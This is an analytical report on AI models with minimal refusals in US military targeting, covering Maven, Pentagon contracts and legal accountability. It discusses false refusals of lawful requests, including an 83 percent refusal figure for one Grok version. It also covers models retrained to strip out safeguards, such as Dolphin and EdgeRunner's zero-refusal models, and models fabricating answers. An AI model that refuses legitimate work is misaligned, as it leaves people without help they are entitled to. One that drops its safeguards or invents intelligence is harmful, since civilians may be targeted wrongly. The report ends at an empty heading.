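# Minimal-refusal AI models in military use, and who answers when the model is blamed

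## What a refusal is and how language models came into military use

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to answer requests written in ordinary language. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok. Since late 2024 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War) has connected all four to its networks, where people use them for work ranging from filling in travel forms to planning air strikes. The companies first built these models for the general public and trained them to decline some requests, including questions about weapons, killing and terrorist tactics. Soldiers need to ask about these subjects often, so the Pentagon now cares how often a model declines. It also matters who is held responsible when an officer acts on a model's output and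 the wrong people are killed.

### Refusal, deflection and abstention

A refusal is a model's statement that it will not do what the user asked, for reasons of safety or policy. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the public version of ChatGPT, when asked to rank targets for drone strikes, replied that it "can't provide a prioritization scheme" for such strikes.

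Models also fail to answer in less obvious ways. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, sort unhelpful replies into several kinds. They work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models and wants them never to refuse, but their categories are useful even to readers who don't share that aim. One kind is deflection, in which the model neither refuses nor answers. If asked to rank six sites, it might describe how armies generally weigh targets, or change the subject. Deflections are harder to count than refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues search each reply for phrases such as "I can't" and have a second model classify only the replies that contain one. A generic reply with none of those phrases would presumably pass as an answer.

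Abstention means that a model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. One of the EdgeRunner test questions asks for the known weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without saying which aircraft carrier. Nobody could answer that, and a good model would say so. *Know Your Limits*, a 2024 survey of the field, uses "abstention" more broadly, for any refusal to answer, including refusals over possible harm. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who seek mental health support from chatbots, counts replies that redirect the conversation as refusals too. Refusal rates from different papers may therefore measure different things.

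The distinction matters in practice because even a buyer who wants no refusals should want abstentions. An officer is safer being told that the model doesn't know than being given a report of a missile battery that doesn't exist. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a test called HalluLens on which leading models invented answers about nonexistent things up to 94 percent of the time. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

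Whether a refusal is correct depends on who is asking, even when the request is worded the same way. ChatGPT's reply about drone strikes is easy to defend when the user could be anyone. But if the user is an air force planner with a lawful list of targets, the same reply is a false refusal, meaning a refusal of a lawful and legitimate request.

### Four things people call guardrails

The drone request can run into four different obstacles, and people tend to call all of them "guardrails".

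The developer produces the refusal just described by training the model on examples of requests it should decline. The resulting tendency is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so no one can remove it by deleting a line of code. The developer can change the tendency by training the model further. Anyone else with a copy of the weights, which some companies publish, can do the same, but a customer who only sends requests to a model on someone else's server can't.

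A filter is a program that runs outside the model. It may block the drone request before the model receives it, or let the model write the ranking and then withhold it from the user. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of controls that act while a model is running, lists several arrangements. Anthropic runs classifiers on its servers that can stop an answer and return a code marking the refusal. OpenAI supplies a framework for checking requests, answers and the use of tools, but whoever builds the application writes the rules. Whoever controls the filter can change it, and that may be the developer, a contractor or the customer. FitzGerald and colleagues got blank replies from some models, attributed them to filters, and categorised them separately because filters are much easier to remove than trained behaviour.

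The developer's usage policy is a set of written rules on what customers may use the model for. Anthropic's covers more than ten categories of harm, including weapons. A policy stops the drone request only if the user obeys it or the company enforces it, for instance by closing an account. The model may well answer a request that the policy forbids. The developer can rewrite its general policy without asking anyone.

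Contract terms bind a particular customer, and changing them takes the agreement of both sides. If the contract forbade using the model to rank targets without human review, the officer's superiors would have to keep the request off the system, and the company would have a legal complaint if they did not. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic's Pentagon contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the two sides fell out when the Pentagon asked to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful use".

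Such an all-lawful-purposes clause lets the government use the model for anything the law allows, but it doesn't change the model's weights. An officer could hold a contract that permits the drone request and still get a refusal from the model. The Pentagon's side knew this. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official complained both about having to negotiate individual uses with the company and about Claude unexpectedly blocking some applications. Conversely, a company could sell a model that almost never refuses and still set strict limits in the contract.

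### How the Maven Smart System works

The best-known military setting for these models is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir runs for US military intelligence and targeting. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

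Maven's first job is to put data from many sources on one map. CSIS reports that in 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to collect this data by hand from unconnected systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that gathering it took 97 percent of their time, leaving 3 percent for analysis. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief has said Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

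Image recognition is the older part of the AI in Maven. These programs search pictures and video for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst then confirms or rejects the label. They are needed because there are too many images for people to search alone. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. The programs output labels, take no requests in words, and have no way to refuse anything, so the argument about refusals does not apply to the part of Maven that first finds an object.

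Language models came later, through a layer of Palantir software, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded. Another supplies assistants that can draw on military data, and a third lets staff build small functions without writing code. An officer might ask which missile launchers have moved since last week and receive a summary with a few points of interest. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns across thousands of image detections and help analysts develop possible courses of action. The models cannot fire weapons. Scientific American writes that Claude "can't pull a trigger" and instead summarises information.

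Writers disagree about how much the language model influences the choice of targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that Palantir added to a working system. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess bomb damage are older than any language model, and Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, whom Defense One cites, says that Claude coordinates the other components and does not itself recommend targets. Kane and Chaudhry give Claude a much larger role, writing that Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, also writes that commanders produced ranked target lists, but says they used "the combined system", without specifying which component does the ranking.

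Defense One's account is the more specific about components, though it is hedged too, and nobody outside the classified system can check it. The distinction between an interface and a recommendation is also less clear than it sounds, because a one-page summary of ten thousand detections leaves most of them out, and the officer will mostly look at the ones it includes.

People approve at several points. Defense One lays out the process as Joshi describes it:

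1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools.
3. A specialist matches weapons to targets.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff issue orders to the units that will fly.

On the Maven screen, a user picks a detected target, compares the available forces by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target.

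Targeting with Maven is very fast. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the targeting speed of a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war and the day a missile hit a school in the city of Minab, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, or about one every minute and a half. Staff build much of the database before a war begins, so this rate doesn't show how long people spent considering each target. But at that speed, whoever gives the final approval relies heavily on checks that other people made, or failed to make, earlier.

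If Defense One is right about Claude's role in Maven, an officer would lose a summary or a draft plan if Claude refused a request, but the map, the yellow boxes and the means of ordering a strike would still work.

### How the models reached military networks

Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contract documents, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Each deal was worth up to $200 million, and the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

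After that, the models came into military use by two routes. One was GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened with Gemini in December 2025 and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The portal can hold sensitive but unclassified material, and much of its use is office work.

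The other route led to the classified networks, where Maven runs and where the Pentagon at first depended on Claude alone. On 27 February 2026, as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI signed an agreement covering classified use. The war with Iran began the next day with Claude still in Maven. According to court filings from June, a government version of Grok was also in Maven during the campaign. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. By then it had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company lost on appeal in September.

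The fullest recent account of which models are in use comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who spoke to reporters on 10 September 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him saying that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Claude and that Maven had switched "months ago". Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Their number had also grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to an official speaking at a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Because the models change so quickly, anyone who wants to trace a decision back to one needs to know the date and the model version, not just that Maven was used.

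### The legal duties and the people who might answer

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, contains two duties that bear directly on targeting. Distinction requires the parties to a war to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as they can, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. Both duties are usually cited from Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified the protocol but accepts the core of both duties as binding.

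The Protocol addresses its main rule on precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". With a system like Maven, that could describe quite a few people, and others are involved less directly. The operator types the question, reads the summary and confirms or rejects the label on an image. The commander approves the target and gives the order. The state fights the war, maintains the target databases, writes the approval rules and signs the contracts. The integrator, Palantir in this case, connects the model to the data and designs the screen that shows its output. The developer trains the model and so decides, more than anyone else, what it will refuse. The developer is also furthest from the strike and may never learn that an officer used its model to plan one.

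## Models sought or sold because they seldom refuse

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026 The Intercept published a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models that would seldom refuse its requests. The Intercept got the document through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The document, numbered P00003, is an expanded version of the prototype contract that OpenAI had signed in 2025. OpenAI's work under it includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The document defines these as versions of OpenAI's models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates".

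The Pentagon blacked out much of the rest. The visible text doesn't explain what the problem sets are, specify which requests the models should stop refusing, or define "minimal" with a number.

OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this wording, and nobody has publicly denied that the Pentagon wanted it. The dispute is over whether OpenAI ever agreed to it.

There is decent evidence that the clause was in the final agreement. OpenAI and the government both signed a separate paper on 6 February 2026 that records OpenAI's agreement to version P00003. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final, signed contracts, not drafts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. When its reporters asked whether the final agreement included the clause, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon replied that they had the signed and executed version.

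Within hours, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer took that back and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, then suggested that the document might be a draft, though he wasn't sure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation but later stopped answering. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

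OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said OpenAI rejected the phrase in a draft and the Pentagon took it out. The Pentagon's spokesperson made a narrower denial, that the phrase doesn't appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. The two sides signed a further version, covering classified networks, on 27 February. If the 6 February text contained the phrase and the later version dropped it, the Pentagon's statement would still be true but OpenAI's would be false.

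A clerical mix-up is quite possible, since a draft and a final text can carry the same version number. But officials would have had to miss the error when they picked out the file, again when they cleared it for release, and again when they confirmed it to a reporter. The final text of 6 February would show whether there was a mix-up, but neither side had produced it when The Intercept published its story. The agreement of 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but everything under it is blacked out. So OpenAI may well be refining models for national security work, but outsiders can't tell to what standard.

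The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles as training data. The lawsuit is a reason to read the outlet's commentary with some care, but it doesn't change what is in the documents.

### Two readings of "minimal"

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". She thinks OpenAI should keep its refusals, but she is also uneasy about private companies setting the guardrails for a war at all, because states bear the legal obligations in war.

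On a narrower reading, the Pentagon only wanted fewer false refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner argue for this on the grounds that military action is inherently violent and soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. They write that a model "must not refuse to answer" a soldier's "legitimate query". A model built to this standard could explain how a roadside bomb works and still decline to help plan the killing of prisoners.

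The definition in the contract document fits both readings. A refusal rate is a fraction, and the document doesn't specify of what. Suppose staff send a model 1,000 requests, 990 legitimate and 10 unlawful. The model refuses 400 of the legitimate requests and all 10 of the unlawful ones, so its refusal rate is 41 percent. If the developer retrains it and removes every false refusal, the rate falls to 1 percent, and the military has lost no safeguard it ought to want. The rate can fall further only if the model answers unlawful requests. "Minimal" could describe 1 percent or zero. Because unlawful requests are presumably rare, anyone who looked only at the overall rate would barely notice the difference.

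The EdgeRunner paper has the same problem. It starts from legitimate queries and ends by arguing for "zero refusals". Zero is the right target on the paper's own tests, because the researchers meant them to contain only questions that soldiers might properly ask. For one test set, they used a model to find and remove queries about illegal activities. But a test without unlawful requests can't show whether a model would refuse one, so a model with excellent judgement would get the same perfect score as a model with no safeguards.

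Khlaaf's reading therefore goes further than the clause's wording requires. But the narrower reading depends on a word such as "lawful" or "legitimate", which the definition lacks, even though Pentagon officials were insisting on "all lawful" uses in negotiations that same month. Perhaps whoever drafted it was tired of false refusals and didn't think about justified ones. The drafting would then be careless rather than sinister, but a developer delivering the model would still have to decide what to do about the ten unlawful requests.

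### Who can get a model that refuses less

Several developers offer models that refuse fewer requests than the usual public ones. These models differ in who can use them and in which refusals the developer has relaxed.

| Product | Who can use it | What the maker relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov (Anthropic) | US national security agencies | Refusals to work with classified material |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | Organisations that Anthropic has approved | Some safeguards on cybersecurity and biology |
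| EdgeRunner's models | Military users | Refusals of legitimate military questions |
| Grok, public version (xAI) | Anyone | Reluctance on taboo subjects |
| Dolphin (Eric Hartford) | Anyone who downloads the weights | Trained refusals in general |

Claude Gov is the mildest case. Anthropic wrote when it announced the models in June 2025 that they refuse less when handling classified information. It makes some sense for a public model to decline a document stamped "Top Secret", since the document may well have been leaked, but intelligence analysts read such documents routinely. The change evidently suited its users, and Scientific American notes that Claude Gov became a preferred option for some defence personnel. Anthropic relaxed these refusals but held firm on the contract limits that the Pentagon disputed.

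The other large developers have been vaguer about what they changed. By February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to give military users their models without many of the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. xAI promised "government-optimized foundation models" for classified work, which could mean fewer refusals, a better grasp of military jargon, or something else.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which differ mainly in their filters. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of the current versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June, its classifiers looked for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, among other things, and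 passed those they flagged to Claude Opus, a less capable model. A Fable user who asks about a software flaw may therefore get a real answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal or deflection, and that answer would not be included in a count of refusals.

There are two versions because a defender and an attacker can send exactly the same request. Both may want to know whether a piece of software has a hole and how to exploit it. Anthropic first offered Mythos in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies used it to look for weaknesses in critical software. More than forty companies had access at first, and by June it was available to 150 organisations in over 15 countries. In effect, Anthropic's staff decide who may ask, instead of leaving that to the model. They can check things the model can't, such as whether the customer really runs a power grid.

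Vetting only works if it keeps unapproved people out, and some reportedly got into the first version of Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Vetted access also overlaps with military use. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, has reportedly used Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic.

EdgeRunner sells to the armed forces and relies on the customer to control who uses the model. It builds on weights that other companies have published. FitzGerald and colleagues started one of their models from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and EdgeRunner then altered the model to make it refuse less. A company that publishes weights largely gives up control over what the model refuses. So even if OpenAI did strike "minimal refusal rates" from its contract, another company could pursue much the same goal with an OpenAI model without asking OpenAI. These published models are smaller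 and weaker than the ones OpenAI keeps on its servers, so a buyer gives up some ability.

xAI has made a selling point of answering what others won't. Elon Musk marketed Grok as "anti-woke" and willing to answer "spicy" questions that other systems avoid, as Lawfare recounts. On the company's page for government buyers, which now uses the name SpaceXSI, the promise is "direct, unfiltered answers grounded in evidence". The page calls such answers critical for intelligence and operational decisions.

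A model that is frank about politics may still refuse to discuss ambushes. In EdgeRunner's tests, one version of Grok 4.1 refused 83 percent of the questions that army veterans had written. EdgeRunner tested the versions xAI sells to everyone, and the one the Pentagon uses may behave quite differently.

The least restricted models are open-weight ones that their makers call uncensored. Eric Hartford, an independent developer, has published a family of these called Dolphin since 2023. He takes existing open models and trains them further on data from which he has removed refusals. In his notes to users, he warns that the model will comply even with unethical requests, advises anyone who offers it as a service to add their own controls, and says that users are responsible for what they produce with it. Anyone can run Dolphin on their own computer, and Hartford has no way to find out who does,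 whereas somebody has checked who the user is with Claude Gov or Mythos.

### How the US military has used Grok

Grok is the clearest case of a model in military use that has a reputation for seldom refusing. On 12 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced in a speech at SpaceX that Grok would join Google's model on Pentagon networks. He wanted the world's leading models on "every unclassified and classified network", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). He also criticised AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", as Fortune (2026) reported.

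xAI's acceptance of the Pentagon's contract terms is a better documented reason for bringing in Grok than a low refusal rate. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quoted a senior official on 19 February as saying that one lab was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and a source identified the lab as xAI. Four days later a defence official confirmed that the company had signed a deal for classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Because the deal concerns contract terms, we can infer little from it about how often Grok refuses.

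Some members of Congress objected in a letter to Hegseth that February (U.S. Senate, 2026). They cited Grok's antisemitic posts from the summer of 2025 and its sexualised images of real people, and asked what restrictions the Pentagon had placed on the use of AI. These complaints are about reliability as well as a model that answers too readily. A model that expresses doubt about the Holocaust has given a false answer, which gives an intelligence officer as much reason to worry as a senator.

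Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) write in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that US forces in the Iran war reportedly engaged about 5,000 targets within 96 hours, "2,000 of which were generated by Grok". If that were right, a chatbot would have proposed two-fifths of the targets.

The number comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centres. On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the military needs Grok. It attached a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

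In a declaration quoted by The Debrief (2026), Stanley wrote that "MSS [Maven Smart System] frontier workflows enabled U.S. forces" to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. He called this a testament to the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model", xAI's government version of Grok. Stanley therefore credits Grok with the efficiency, but he wrote that workflows in Maven enabled the strikes.

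Lawyers and commentators then made the claim stronger. The government's brief, the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), quotes the declaration but makes Grok the subject of the sentence, so that Grok, working through Maven, "enabled" the strikes. Woodcock and Dorsey replaced "enabled" with "generated". The Debrief went further, writing in its introduction that Grok had fired the missiles, which nothing it quotes supports. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* points out that the filing doesn't describe Grok as making battlefield decisions independently.

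The 2,000 figure is real, but it counts targets that US forces struck while using Maven. The filing gives no number for targets that Grok proposed. Software that helped a planner match an aircraft to a target already on the list could fairly count as "enabling" the strike. The government also had a motive to make Grok sound important, because it was trying to keep xAI's turbines running.

It is also uncertain how much of the work was done by Grok and how much by Claude. Central Command reportedly used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" during the opening strikes (Olson, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, 2026). Grok's classified deal was five days old when the war began. On 12 March, nearly two weeks into the war, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that his company's products ran with Anthropic's models and that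 it would "probably" add other companies' models (Bloomberg, *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat*, 2026).

If Karp was speaking precisely, Grok wasn't yet part of Palantir's products during the first four days of the war. Stanley's sentence doesn't date the 96 hours, so he may have meant a later period. He may instead have used "frontier workflows" to cover several companies' models, including Claude. Karp may also have been speaking imprecisely on television, or describing Palantir's products in general rather than the military's version of Maven. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. Common Dreams adds that Stanley's statement identified none of the 2,000 targets, so outsiders can't check particular strikes to find out.

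The declaration is better evidence of Grok's general role. In it, Stanley swore that the Pentagon uses the Grok Gov Model in Maven for "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment".

The U.S. Department of Justice told a court that the military needs Grok because only three companies' models were suitable for critical work on Secret and Top Secret networks, and because Grok has features "found in no other frontier AI model". It didn't argue that Grok refuses less than the others.

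## The case for answering every lawful military request

The Pentagon's leaders and at least one company that sells to the armed forces think a military model should answer every lawful request. In their view, the chain of command decides what is lawful, and the model's job is to help.

Hegseth turned this view into policy on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026). He ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The strategy covers usage policies and contracts but doesn't mention refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner address these, arguing that the model itself must not refuse a soldier's legitimate question.

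No single document contains the whole case. Put together, it consists of four arguments:

1. Armed forces may lawfully kill enemy fighters and destroy military objectives. They can't plan this without asking about killing and destruction. So a military model should answer such questions.
2. Soldiers ask some questions when time is short and lives are at risk. A refusal leaves them with less information or less time. So refusals will cost lives.
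3. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials under them decide how the country uses force. A vendor that can block a lawful use takes over part of that decision, though nobody voted for it. So vendors shouldn't have that power.
4. A model that does as it is told makes no decision of its own. A commander decides, under rules that require checks. So it is clear who is responsible.

A policy of answering every lawful request requires someone or something to separate the lawful requests from the unlawful ones. If the model does this, it will sometimes have to refuse. Most supporters seem to have in mind that people will do it instead, so that the model can answer everything. Their case then depends on how well those people separate the requests.

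### Violence and time pressure

The argument from lawful violence is right that a violent subject alone is no reason to refuse a request, since an army engineer has to be able to ask how to destroy a bridge. But the law of war regulates violence in detail, and two equally violent requests can differ completely in law. An officer may plan to attack a barracks at night, when the most soldiers will be asleep inside, but may not plan the same kind of attack on a working hospital full of patients. The argument therefore supports removing false refusals, but not having a model help plan the hospital attack.

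A supporter could reply that American officers don't ask for such things, or that their superiors would stop them. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how well the military supervises itself and needs its own evidence.

Time pressure is one argument for answering. A medic treating someone who has breathed in nerve agent might ask the model about antidote doses and get a polite refusal to discuss chemical weapons. This would be one of the "time-critical and dangerous situations" that FitzGerald and colleagues write about.

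There is little evidence of how often refusals hurt people. FitzGerald and colleagues counted refusals but didn't study the consequences, and they make the argument without citing a case in which a refusal hurt anybody. Such a case would be hard to find in public, since the relevant records are mostly classified and the models are new to military work, so the lack of examples is weak evidence either way.

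How much harm a refusal does also depends on what else the person can do. The medic may have no time to do anything else. A planning staff building a target list weeks before a war can reword the question, try another model or look the answer up. Answers can also get people killed, if a confidently worded summary describes a clinic as a command post. So the argument is strong for urgent questions from people in danger but much weaker for target planning, where an hour's delay usually does far less harm than hitting the wrong building.

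Hegseth makes a different argument about speed. He wrote in the strategy that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend. The strategy has no estimate of either risk. Emil Michael said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Both men were talking about how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI.

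From the Pentagon's point of view, a model that unexpectedly refuses a lawful request is badly aligned, and so is one that reports a missile battery that doesn't exist. A commander who dislikes refusals and wants dependable answers therefore has good reason to want better alignment, even if it takes longer.

### Democratic control

The argument from democratic control is the best of the four. Its fullest official statement is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. In it Trump describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process, through civilian and military leaders, to the people who carry out a mission. He orders agencies to make sure no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge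 and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

It would be alarming if a company could switch off part of a military operation because its executives disapproved of the war. Even Khlaaf, who defends OpenAI's refusals, has a similar concern. The rule on modification also makes sense, because the government needs to know when a model changes. Developers retrain their models often, and Hegseth wants new ones in service within 30 days of their public release. A unit could rely on a model for a task in March and find in April that it refuses the same request because the developer retrained it with the general public in mind.

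But cutting off a system in use is different from stating its limits before the sale. A government that signs a contract with known limits has chosen to accept them, and it could have bought from another vendor. Supporters can reply that sometimes there is no other vendor. That argument was strong in February 2026, when the Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic while depending on Claude for its classified work, but it is weaker now that several companies supply those networks. Trump's memorandum also directs agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors, which reduces any one vendor's power to block anything.

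The Pentagon doesn't object to every limit that companies set. In June 2026 Michael said that developers have a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of their models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was referring to cyber weapons and gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example. This is consistent with wanting models to answer every lawful military request if one accepts that a government has an authority to use force that the public lacks. On that view, the company should be careful about what it lets the public do and should leave decisions about military use to the government.

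But "elected government" also includes Congress, which never voted on the "any lawful use" rule. The rule came from a memorandum by an appointed official. If democratic control is the reason to reject a vendor's limits, it is at least as good a reason to accept limits that Congress enacts.

### Responsibility when the model obeys

The administration makes the argument from clear responsibility in its publicity for the memorandum. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises to "preserve clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the memorandum does place accountability within that chain rather than with outside regulators.

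Trump's memorandum is narrower than the publicity suggests. He makes commanders and agency heads accountable for specific obligations on censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, and Americans' privacy and civil liberties. He doesn't spell out who answers if a model's summary leads to a strike on civilians abroad. Commanders already have duties under the law of war, so this omission leaves no legal gap, but the memorandum adds nothing to those duties. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), thinks Trump only "pays lip service" even to the domestic protections.

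The premise that an obedient model makes no decision of its own is also doubtful, because any summary it writes affects what the commander sees. Whether a person's approval means much in those conditions is an empirical question about human judgement. Even if it does, the argument still assumes that military rules make someone check the facts and that reviews catch systems that don't work.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

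The Pentagon's best-known rule on the subject is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The department first issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains the Pentagon's main terms. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Pentagon requires all weapon systems to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it has never formally defined that phrase. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

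The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before the department develops and deploys it, unless the weapon is exempt, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A contract that allows "any lawful use" could therefore cover fully autonomous weapons, as long as they passed the required reviews and were otherwise legal.

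The directive's senior review probably doesn't cover decision-support systems such as Maven. Suppose a language model ranks twenty sites, a planner picks the top one, and a pilot bombs it. The bomb isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target, however much the ranking influenced that choice. The software isn't one either, because it doesn't launch anything. On a plain reading, officials could therefore connect a new language model to the targeting process without triggering the review. The directive would still require human judgement over the use of the bomb, but its standard doesn't specify how far the planner may trust a ranking.

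Outside experts see the same gap. Just Security finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fall under the Pentagon's definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would require a new definition, which suggests that the present one is inadequate.

Trump's memorandum offered a chance to fix this by ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. No revised version has appeared in news coverage since then, although the Pentagon may have issued one without publicity.

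Congress may legislate first. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 with rules for both autonomous weapons and military AI. The bill would write the directive's reviews into law, require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and create a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion, and that summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive.

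Hegseth's strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements" that slow AI down. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a statute, so the strategy's wording would allow the board to waive parts of it.

### How well the Pentagon follows its own guidance

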